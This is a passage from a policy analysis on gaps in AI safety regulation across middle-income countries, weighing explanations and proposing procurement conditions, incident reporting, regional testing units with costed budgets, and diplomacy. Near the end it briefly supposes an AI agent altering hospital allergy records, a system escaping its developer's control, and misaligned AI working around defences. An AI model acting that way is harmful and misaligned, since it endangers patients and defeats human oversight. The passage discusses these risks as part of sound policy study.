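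Copyright may be a bigger obstacle. The AI bill would require companies to pay rights holders when they train commercial models on copyrighted work, which The Rio Times calls the most contentious part of the debate. Technology companies warn that this would push training abroad and undermine 23 billion reais ($4.1 billion) of government investment in AI. Creators reply that unless payment is enforceable, companies will profit from their work without paying for it. The safety duties are in the same bill, so they have to wait until the dispute is settled, even though it has little to do with incident reports or dangerous capabilities.

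#### Vietnam's drafts

Vietnam's law fits the company-pressure explanation better, at least on the surface. The cuts its drafters made in 2025 all helped companies, and one removed the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to frontier risk.

Vietnam's published drafts show what changed but not who asked for it. A government that wanted foreign investment could have made the same cuts without any company complaining, so the case can't be used to choose between company pressure and the priority on growth as explanations.

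Companies can also affect a law before anyone drafts it. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal and colleagues which found that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. If that happens, some provisions will never appear in any draft, and comparing drafts will understate company influence.

### Slow legislation

The Brazilian bill has now spent nearly two years in the Chamber. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week for three reasons. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the report on the bill, other business was blocking the voting agenda, and the Chamber wanted an agreement with the Senate first. An agreement matters because the Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made.

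Eight days later Ribeiro, the legislator responsible for Brazil's main AI safety duties, asked colleagues to give priority to a different bill, one with incentives for investment in data centres, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). Ribeiro didn't want to put the incentives into the AI bill. The Chamber later put off its vote on the AI bill until after the October elections, and by then the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

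Delay in Congress explains much of the gap in Brazil, but the National Council of Justice and the electoral court both issued binding AI rules while Congress was still debating. Neither needed a vote in Congress, and each already had authority over the people it wanted to regulate.

Kenya's Senate bill is much newer. It dates from 19 February 2026 and was still in committee on 30 July. Five months is not long for a bill that would create an AI commissioner and new duties for companies, so it is too early to call the bill a failure. Nigeria's bill, from November 2025, was also in committee. It also covers the digital economy and online government, which may help or hurt its chances, depending on how much legislators want those parts.

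Passing these bills would close only some of the gaps. Schwab and colleagues say in their discussion that the Brazilian, Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills would all impose reporting duties on providers, but their more detailed results, which count provisions in the bills, show no such duty for Chile or Nigeria. If those results are right, Nigeria would still have no rule for reporting AI incidents after enacting its bill.

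Slow parliaments can't be the main reason for gaps that remain after a law has passed. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law just over nine weeks after the draft of 6 October 2025. The ruling Communist Party controls the legislature, so Brazil or Kenya couldn't easily move as fast. The speed also left much of the work unfinished, including the official list of high-risk systems and the methods for assessing them. The law doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Peru has had an AI law since 2023 and has no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI either.

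### An agenda set abroad

Some governments may see frontier safety as a concern of rich countries, or as an excuse to limit what others can build. If so, we would expect them to avoid international work on frontier safety and focus on dependence and unequal power.

Kenya's strategy and India's guidelines, for example, discuss dependence on foreign AI. Yet both countries take part in international work on AI safety. Kenya joined the international network of testing institutes and drafted one of the most demanding bills in the survey. India hosted the 2026 AI summit. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria all nominated experts to the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. Distrust may affect which risks these governments emphasise, but it has not led them to reject AI safety.

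Exclusion is a different problem, and there is better evidence for it. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. None was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after it had finished the text. Iluobe and Selvan warn that African countries could end up in "governance dependency", applying rules that others wrote for different conditions.

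However, taking part in the negotiations doesn't seem to produce stronger national rules. Peru was one of the eleven states but has no general-purpose AI provisions on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting. Kenya and Nigeria were not among them, yet both drafted demanding bills. The convention covers AI in general, so Peru's negotiators may have had little reason to discuss frontier models. Exclusion is a good reason to expect international rules to fit African conditions badly, but it is a poor explanation for the gaps in each country's own laws.

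### Do countries with less AI industry write stricter bills?

Schwab and colleagues note that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the strictest duties in their sample, while several countries with more developed AI industries prefer voluntary rules. They ask whether countries with less developed AI industries tend to draft stricter rules, but leave the question open.

This is plausible because a country with few AI companies has few companies to oppose a strict bill, and foreigners would bear most of the costs. Japan and Singapore would have more to lose from such a bill.

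The evidence is thin, though. Only four bills support the pattern, and South Korea, which has a large technology industry and binding duties on developers, does not fit it. Peru and South Africa have no frontier developer and much less AI industry than Japan, but they haven't produced strict bills for general-purpose AI. Three of the four countries are in the lower half of the paper's ranking, but that ranking combines factors such as economic size, military strength and diplomacy, and was not designed to measure the size of a country's AI industry.

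The same pattern could arise because the texts are at different stages of the legislative process. Bills are often strictest before companies and ministries have had time to seek changes. Brazil's became milder just before the Senate vote, and Vietnam's lost several duties before becoming law. Kenya's bill had been in the Senate for only five months when the survey closed, so differences between it and South Korea's enacted law may reflect how legislation weakens over time more than they reflect either country's industry. A fairer test would compare the Kenyan law, if the bill passes, with the version the Senate received in February.

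### Is it reasonable to leave safety out?

Some people would defend these gaps. Iluobe and Selvan describe the view that AI safety is a luxury good, which a country turns to once it has met more basic needs. They cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who questioned whether Africa should be talking about AI while it lacks electricity. On this view, it is sensible for a government with few capable officials to assign them to clinics and power lines.

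The argument is stronger once it accounts for how little influence these governments have over foreign developers. As an invented example, suppose an AI disaster that would cost Kenya $6.5 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, which is an expected loss of $65 million a year. If a Kenyan rule barely affected a developer in California and cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would save an expected $65,000 a year, which might not pay for the staff to run it. Someone can therefore take frontier risk seriously and still think that Kenya should spend its money on something else.

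Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, makes a similar case for all countries without a frontier developer. Leicht thinks that these countries' attempts to constrain frontier development never achieved much and are now counterproductive, and that they would do better to govern how people use AI at home. They may still benefit from the EU's rules if those rules make a model safer everywhere. An expert reviewer attributed the lack of AI rules in Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, to its reliance on the reach of EU law. If Switzerland can reasonably rely on EU law, it is hard to call Kenya negligent for doing the same.

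Iluobe and Selvan accept that the luxury argument has some merit, but they give two replies. The first is that the most important risks for African countries are not distant. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. The second is that dependence on foreign technology is building up now and will be harder to reverse later, so safety, unlike a luxury, may become more expensive if governments put it off.

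This is a good reply for harms that have already begun. It supports incident reporting and tests of local products, both of which cost much less than a frontier laboratory. It is less convincing on frontier risk, because Kenya has little influence over foreign developers and the urgency of election disinformation doesn't change that. The point about dependence applies to frontier models too, but it is mainly a reason to keep other suppliers available and to negotiate early.

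They also reply that the choice between safety and development isn't fixed. Politicians and companies help to create it when they talk up AI's benefits, play down its limits and reward quick adoption. If so, governments' neglect of safety doesn't show that they have weighed the two and decided that safety would mean giving up too much development.

That is true, but a priority can have political origins and still be correct. Iluobe and Selvan also don't trace any particular omission in an African strategy to a company's influence. They remove a reason to trust governments' choices, but they don't show which choices are wrong.

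The prioritisation argument works best for expensive measures with little local effect, such as secure laboratories for testing whether models help with weapons. It doesn't justify omitting the deadline from a reporting rule that already names a recipient, since adding "within 72 hours" takes almost no money or effort. Many of the gaps in these plans would also take little to fill.

### Which explanation fits which gap

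| Missing function | Explanations that fit best | Cases that rule out a simpler story |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk duties | Little influence over foreign developers; a preference for familiar harms and for cheaper rules | Vietnam drafted duties for models and then removed them, so ignorance isn't enough |
| Evaluation of products | Slow legislation in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria; too few standards and qualified assessors in Vietnam | Vietnam passed a law and still lacked assessment methods, so slow legislation isn't enough |
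| Incident reporting | No body with AI incidents as its job; little political pressure to create one | Canada, Switzerland and the UAE lack the duty too, so poverty isn't enough |
| Testing capacity | Shortages of money, staff and access to models | India underspent its AI budget, and Britain's institute has access but no power to act, so neither money nor access is enough |

The explanation for the gap in testing capacity is the best supported, because the costs are easy to see and the people who run tests describe the same shortages. The explanation for the gap in incident reporting rests mostly on ruling out alternatives. Neither poverty nor the lack of a domestic developer explains it well, and nobody has asked officials in these countries why they left out a duty to report incidents.

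The gap on frontier risk is the hardest to explain with confidence. Almost every country in the survey lacks a binding duty on developers, so there are few countries with one to compare against. The EU and South Korea have acted, but they differ from Kenya or Peru in wealth, industry, market size and much else, and any of these differences could be the reason.

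## What middle-income states could do about safety and evaluation

A government worried about AI can try to influence the companies that build the models, or it can prepare its own country for whatever they build. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that states without a frontier developer should give up on influence and concentrate on preparation. Most of the rest of this section depends on whether Leicht is right.

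### How much influence do these states have?

Leicht's main evidence is the EU, which has a much larger market than any of the seven main countries. Leicht expects that whenever an EU rule seriously burdens an AI developer, the developer will ask the American government for help and the EU will back down. The EU's data protection law worked partly because few politicians were paying attention while companies adapted to it, whereas AI has had their attention almost from the start. Leicht thinks treaties are even less promising, because no American government would let other countries dictate how its companies develop AI.

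Leicht also argues that a state has limited goodwill in Washington and few AI experts, so using them on frontier rules leaves less of both for defending its hospitals and banks. Leicht would rather governments invest in defences against misuse and protect their economies.

Leicht writes mainly about advanced economies, and acknowledges in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that low- and middle-income countries have fewer options and usually no strategically vital assets to misuse. The claim about weak influence therefore applies even more strongly to Kenya than to France, but the claim about wasted leverage applies less because Kenya has little leverage.

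Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, start from a similar premise but recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that very capable AI would do more damage in countries that already have armed conflict, weak institutions and economies built on cheap labour. They add that AI could manipulate people more easily where they trust it, and cite a survey that found more trust in AI among people in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries.

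Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic rules would help much. People can get around a ban on a foreign chatbot with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. A government could try to restrict the data centres that run the model, but it might not know which ones to target, and they may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want governments to act while developers are still building these systems. They recommend expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, national policies that address it, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments.

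Both sides agree that the danger is serious, but each criticises the other's plan more convincingly than it defends its own. Abungu and colleagues give no example of a coalition of poorer states changing a developer's decision. Leicht doesn't show that a government with very few AI specialists could build good defences in time.

Schwab and colleagues offer a way to avoid part of this dispute. They argue that a state can close many gaps alone, before any international agreement, by connecting its existing rules and institutions. They also point out that most of the jurisdictions they studied already do what Leicht recommends, because those jurisdictions' rules mainly cover purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks.

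Middle-income states could also make use of the EU's powers over model developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a lead author on the paper with Abungu, has proposed that poorer countries send the EU evidence it can act on. A proper test of Leicht's prediction will come when the Commission orders a change that a developer strongly resists.

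For now, the United States and its AI developers generally have more influence over middle-income states than those states have over them. Leicht reports that the first list of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model included no company or government outside the United States, and that the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to extend the list. A country that depends on American models has to consider this before threatening their developers.

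A poorer state cannot realistically build a rival model. In an interview introduced by Tom Reed, Leicht estimates that a frontier programme for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, nearly as much as Kenya's GDP.

### Buying AI on conditions

A government has the most influence over a company while it is deciding whether to pay it. It doesn't need a new law to put conditions in a contract, and a foreign supplier that wants the money has to accept them or negotiate. A health ministry buying a triage tool could require:

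- test results on local cases, in the languages that patients and staff use
- the developer's safety documents for the underlying model, in the fullest version it gives to customers anywhere
- notice before the underlying model changes, with a repeat test afterwards
- a report to the ministry within 72 hours of a serious incident, whether or not a law requires one
- the right to retest the product and withhold payment if it fails.

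The condition on safety documents exists because developers can easily give European customers more information than they give everyone else. The local supplier may not have the documents, but it can ask the developer for them and tell the ministry if the developer refuses, which would at least be useful for the buyer to know.

Japan already does some of this. According to Schwab and colleagues, its 2026 procurement guideline for generative AI specifies what evidence a supplier must produce and includes provisions on reporting incidents. It applies the same rules to suppliers wherever their models come from.

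How well this works depends on the size of the contract. Suppose the evidence costs a supplier $50,000 to produce. That is 2.5% of a $2 million contract, which the supplier will probably pay, but half of a $100,000 contract, so the supplier will charge more or decline to bid. If ten governments each offered a $100,000 contract and accepted the same evidence, the cost would fall to 5% of the contracts' combined value. Small countries therefore have good reason to copy each other's requirements, although each would still need some tests in its own languages.

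Procurement conditions also miss any AI the government doesn't buy. A nurse can open a free chatbot on a phone, and no contract covers it. The conditions can miss donated tools too, which matters when the Gates Foundation and OpenAI are bringing AI to African clinics. A ministry should test donated tools the same way it tests purchased ones, since patients face the same risk from both.

Governments may also be tempted to use procurement to protect local AI companies. Leicht warns that rules favouring domestic models leave a country's firms with worse tools, so those firms then need protection too. Leicht says such rules already exist in large parts of Europe and East Asia, whereas Schwab and colleagues found none in their sample. This may be because their survey collected safety provisions and could easily have left out purchasing preferences. A requirement for evidence should apply wherever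 the model was built, because domestic models can also give bad medical advice.

Regulators that issue licences have similar leverage over private companies. The United Arab Emirates' central bank has published guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that a bank that ignored it would risk losing its licence. India's central bank could give its own committee's recommendations the same force.

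### Finishing rules that already exist

Many rules lack one piece they need to work. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the prohibitions in their survey don't specify who would notice a breach. The prohibitions that Dubai's international financial centre issued in 2023 had this gap. In 2026 the centre added a certification framework, with accredited bodies to check compliance, and did not have to rewrite the original rules.

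The same approach would suit incident reporting, where the missing piece is often a deadline or a penalty.

| Country | What is missing | Who could add it |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | A stated penalty for not reporting an AI incident | The Government, in its planned decree on penalties |
| Brazil | A deadline for providers in the AI bill | Congress now, or sectoral authorities if the bill passes |
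| India | A deadline for reports under the rules for online platforms | The ministry that issued the rules |
| Kenya | A working channel, with a defined trigger and deadline | The Government, with parliament adding any penalty that needs a law |
| Nigeria | Any duty to report AI incidents | Legislators, while the bill is in committee |
| Peru | A duty aimed at general-purpose AI | The Government, if the existing law gives it the power |
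| South Africa | Any AI reporting duty | The officials redrafting the policy, followed by parliament |

Governments can base the report form on a common framework proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The framework has 29 criteria, and a small ministry could start with the ones it will use, such as the model's name and version, what happened, who was affected and whether the system is still running. The deadline can vary with the severity of the incident, as the committee set up by India's central bank suggested.

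A company with no local office is harder to penalize, so the practical solution is to penalize one that has an office, such as a local supplier. For example, a supplier that hides an incident could lose its right to bid for public contracts for two years. It would then have a strong reason to demand prompt warnings from the American developer whose model it uses. This would not help with developers that have no local supplier, or with incidents the supplier never hears of.

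Testing bodies need a similar connection. Almost none of those in the survey can act on their own findings, but a government could fix this without giving its institute enforcement powers. It could require the relevant regulator to reply within 30 days to any finding of serious danger. The regulator could still choose not to act, but it would have to publish its reasons. India could set up this arrangement between its safety institute and its central bank.

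### Sending incident reports to the EU

A Kenyan official who learns that a model has given dangerous advice in fifty clinics can warn the clinics but has no power to make the developer change the model. Iradukunda, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, proposes giving the evidence to an authority that has that power.

A country would first set up a database of serious incidents, using the categories of harm in the EU's code of practice. When a report suggested a fault in the model itself, officials would remove patients' personal details from the report and send it to the EU's AI Office with the relevant logs. The AI Office could then question the developer, evaluate the model or require a fix. In a serious case, it could have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

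Kenya would benefit if the developer fixed the model everywhere. Withdrawing it from Europe would not protect anyone in Nairobi, but it would clearly warn Kenyan buyers.

This requires little extra from a country that already collects incident reports, but it depends heavily on the EU's AI Office, which has no obvious duty to investigate a foreign report. The office's strongest powers concern the most capable models and the severe risks listed in EU law, so it may have no reason to act on a report of a mistranslated symptom in Kiswahili. Iradukunda warns that the office has too few resources for its mandate, and that the richer side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships.

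ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* warns that the EU's postponement of large parts of its AI Act makes the law less dependable for African partners to build on. The delays matter less here because the powers over model developers have taken effect. But a country that relies on those powers should also send its reports to other testing institutes and to the developer, which may fix an embarrassing fault without being ordered to.

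### Sharing testers and selling tests

Several proposals would pool testing across Africa. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for an African AI Safety Institute, test sets in at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* also recommends a regional approach.

Members of a regional unit would share engineers, computing power and negotiators while keeping their local experts. To combine their results, they would have to agree on test methods and how to mark answers. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends coordinating evaluations so that countries can compare and check their results.

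The arrangement could fail if members stop paying or argue over where to put the office, or if a government blocks publication of a bad result about a system it has just bought. The founding agreement should let the unit publish even if one member objects, and require members to pay a year in advance.

India could also sell testing to other countries. It has a large software workforce, shared computing power and researchers who already adapt tests to local conditions. A ministry in another country could send an Indian laboratory a product, a set of local test cases and a pass mark, and receive a signed report. Vietnam might be an early customer, because five of its high-risk systems need outside certification by March 2027. Its government would first have to recognise the Indian laboratory.

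This fits the advice in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) that middle powers should compete on adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. A bank or hospital is more likely to adopt AI that someone competent has tested. Export income could also keep a team of testers employed between government projects.

A laboratory that depends on fees may become reluctant to fail its customers' products. The ministry buying the product should choose the laboratory, even if the supplier pays, and should receive every result, not only the final one. An Indian laboratory would also need Kenyan nurses to write the questions and mark the answers when it tests a product for a Kenyan clinic, and it would need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

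### What a small unit would cost

Suppose a lower-middle-income country wants a unit that can test public-sector AI and handle incident reports. The unit employs eight people: a director, four test engineers, two incident analysts and a lawyer who writes contract conditions. The pay rates and other prices below are assumptions unless the text cites a source.

The director costs $60,000 a year, each engineer $45,000, each analyst $30,000 and the lawyer $40,000, for a permanent staff total of $340,000. An engineer's pay is nearly ten times the highest income per person in the lower-middle-income group, but people with these skills can find well-paid work abroad.

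The unit runs twelve tests a year, each the size of the earlier example: 1,000 questions, three models and five languages, or 500 hours of marking. Two people mark every answer separately, because a single marker's mistakes are hard to spot:

12 tests × 500 hours × 2 markers × $10 an hour = $120,000

The unit also writes four new sets of questions a year and uses each set three times, as models change. Writing 4,000 questions at 15 minutes each takes 1,000 hours and costs $10,000. Translating them into four more languages at $3 per question per language costs $48,000.

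Each year, the unit runs one broad survey of models as large as Stanford's HELM project, which cost about $38,000 in fees. GPU time, at an assumed $3 an hour, adds $58,500. The twelve smaller tests add $900 in fees, at the earlier estimate of $75 each. The total computing cost is about $97,000. Testing newer models that write long chains of reasoning, or agents that work for hours, could cost considerably more.

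Finally, the country sets aside $150,000 for an office, a reporting website, security and travel.

The alternative is to join a regional unit with four other countries. The unit has a director paid $80,000, eight engineers paid $70,000 each, and two people paid $60,000 each to handle contracts and negotiate with developers. It runs four broad surveys a year. Each country keeps two incident analysts and one engineer at home and pays for its own questions and marking.

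| Yearly cost | National unit | Regional member's spending at home | Whole regional unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | $340,000 | $105,000 | $760,000 |
| Marking answers | $120,000 | $120,000 | – |
| Writing and translating questions | $58,000 | $58,000 | – |
| Computing and model fees | $97,000 | $1,000 | $386,000 |
| Office, website, security and travel | $150,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
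| **Total** | **$765,000** | **$334,000** | **$1,396,000** |

Each member pays about $279,000 toward the regional unit and $613,000 in total when its spending at home is included, which is $152,000 less than a national unit would cost. The saving is only about a fifth because so much of the work has to be done in each country. Members benefit more from access to a bigger technical team and four broad surveys a year instead of one. The regional option is cheaper only if at least four countries share the cost. With three, each would spend about $799,000.

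These figures depend most on salaries. Doubling the salaries of the national unit's engineers would add $180,000, while doubling the price of GPU time would add $58,500.

The two analysts should be enough to begin with. If each works 1,700 hours a year and a report takes four hours, they can handle 850 reports a year. That is more than twice the number the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025, though a good national channel might receive many reports that never reach a public database.

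A government that can't decide between the two units could start with the $334,000 of work that both require. People would read incident reports and mark answers in local languages, and the government could rent engineering help while neighbouring countries negotiated. Neither budget covers secure laboratories or tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

Africa's proposed language tests also look affordable on these assumptions. Translating one set of 1,000 questions into 24 more languages would cost $72,000. Marking one model's answers in all 25 languages would take about 833 hours and cost $8,300, or twice that with two markers. Recruiting qualified markers in every language might be harder than funding the work.

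### Bargaining with other governments

Delegates at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 adopted the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that 88 countries had adopted it, including the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the number at 91 countries and international organisations.

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. Its seven themes include access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, science and skills. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, so a government that signed would break no obligation if it never tested a model. The wording on particular projects is weaker still. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), the signatories "took note of" a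 voluntary network of scientific institutions and acknowledged a voluntary platform for sharing knowledge about AI for social empowerment.

The AI companies' promises on usage data and languages are separate from the declaration and equally voluntary, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* explains. A middle-income government could use both documents in later negotiations, for instance to ask a company for the usage data it promised, or to ask other governments to pay for language tests under the theme of trusted systems.

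India made a more concrete gain alongside the summit by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains and advanced manufacturing, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The agreement shows what a large country can get by offering something the United States wants, though it was not about safety. India could use the same relationship to ask for earlier access to models for its testers. Kenya or Peru would probably need partners for a similar request to be taken seriously.

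Poorer states outnumber richer ones at the United Nations. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks the UN's dialogue on AI to make it easier for national and regional approaches to work together. A common form for reporting AI incidents would be a sensible start, because governments could adopt it without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to ban. Leicht's objection is strong against more ambitious plans, because a majority vote can't force the United States or China to restrict a developer.

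The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that middle powers couldn't enforce a pause in AI development, but could convene talks and draft standards that rival powers would not propose themselves. It favours measures that each side would want to follow anyway, such as a hotline for calming crises set off by automated systems.

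The next opportunity is the G20, a group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Brazil, India and South Africa are G20 members. Kenya and Nigeria can work through the African Union, which also has a seat, but Peru and Vietnam would have to rely on others.

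The middle-income members should ask for a specific duty to disclose incidents, because a general promise to keep humans in control would be hard to enforce. When a developer reports an incident to its home government, that government should promptly tell every country where the incident affected people or computer systems. If a foreign AI agent altered a hospital's allergy records, for example, the hospital might then learn of the change before a patient took the wrong drug.

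Even the United States has some reason to accept this, because a foreign system could harm its own hospitals. Developers may object that early warnings would reveal security flaws, so the compact could let governments share details confidentially at first and publish them once the flaws are fixed.

### Risks that no domestic measure reaches

Kenya's procurement rules can't prevent someone abroad from using an AI model to make a pathogen, and its borders may not keep the pathogen out. The same is true of a system that escapes its developer's control on foreign servers. Abungu and colleagues list misaligned AI, whose consequences could extend to human extinction, among their six dangers. Even a perfectly drafted reporting law in Nigeria would lower that risk only if the reports changed what a developer did.

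For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can ensure that this happens. A middle-income state usually can't test a model that a company is using internally and hasn't released, and may not even know that the model exists.

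Once people have downloaded copies of an open-weight model, neither the local government nor the developer can reliably recall them. A ministry can refuse to buy products built on a dangerous model, but that won't stop a criminal with enough computing power from continuing to use it.

Safety rules also cannot prevent some economic damage. If a foreign bank replaces its call centre in India or Kenya with AI, the workers lose their jobs even when the model works exactly as intended, so testing the model locally would not protect them.

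States can still limit the damage from some of these risks. They can improve disease surveillance, keep paper procedures for when a hospital's computers fail, and fix flaws in power station software before attackers find them. These measures fit Leicht's advice on preparing for misuse, and many would help in disasters unrelated to AI. They offer little protection against a capable AI system actively working around them.
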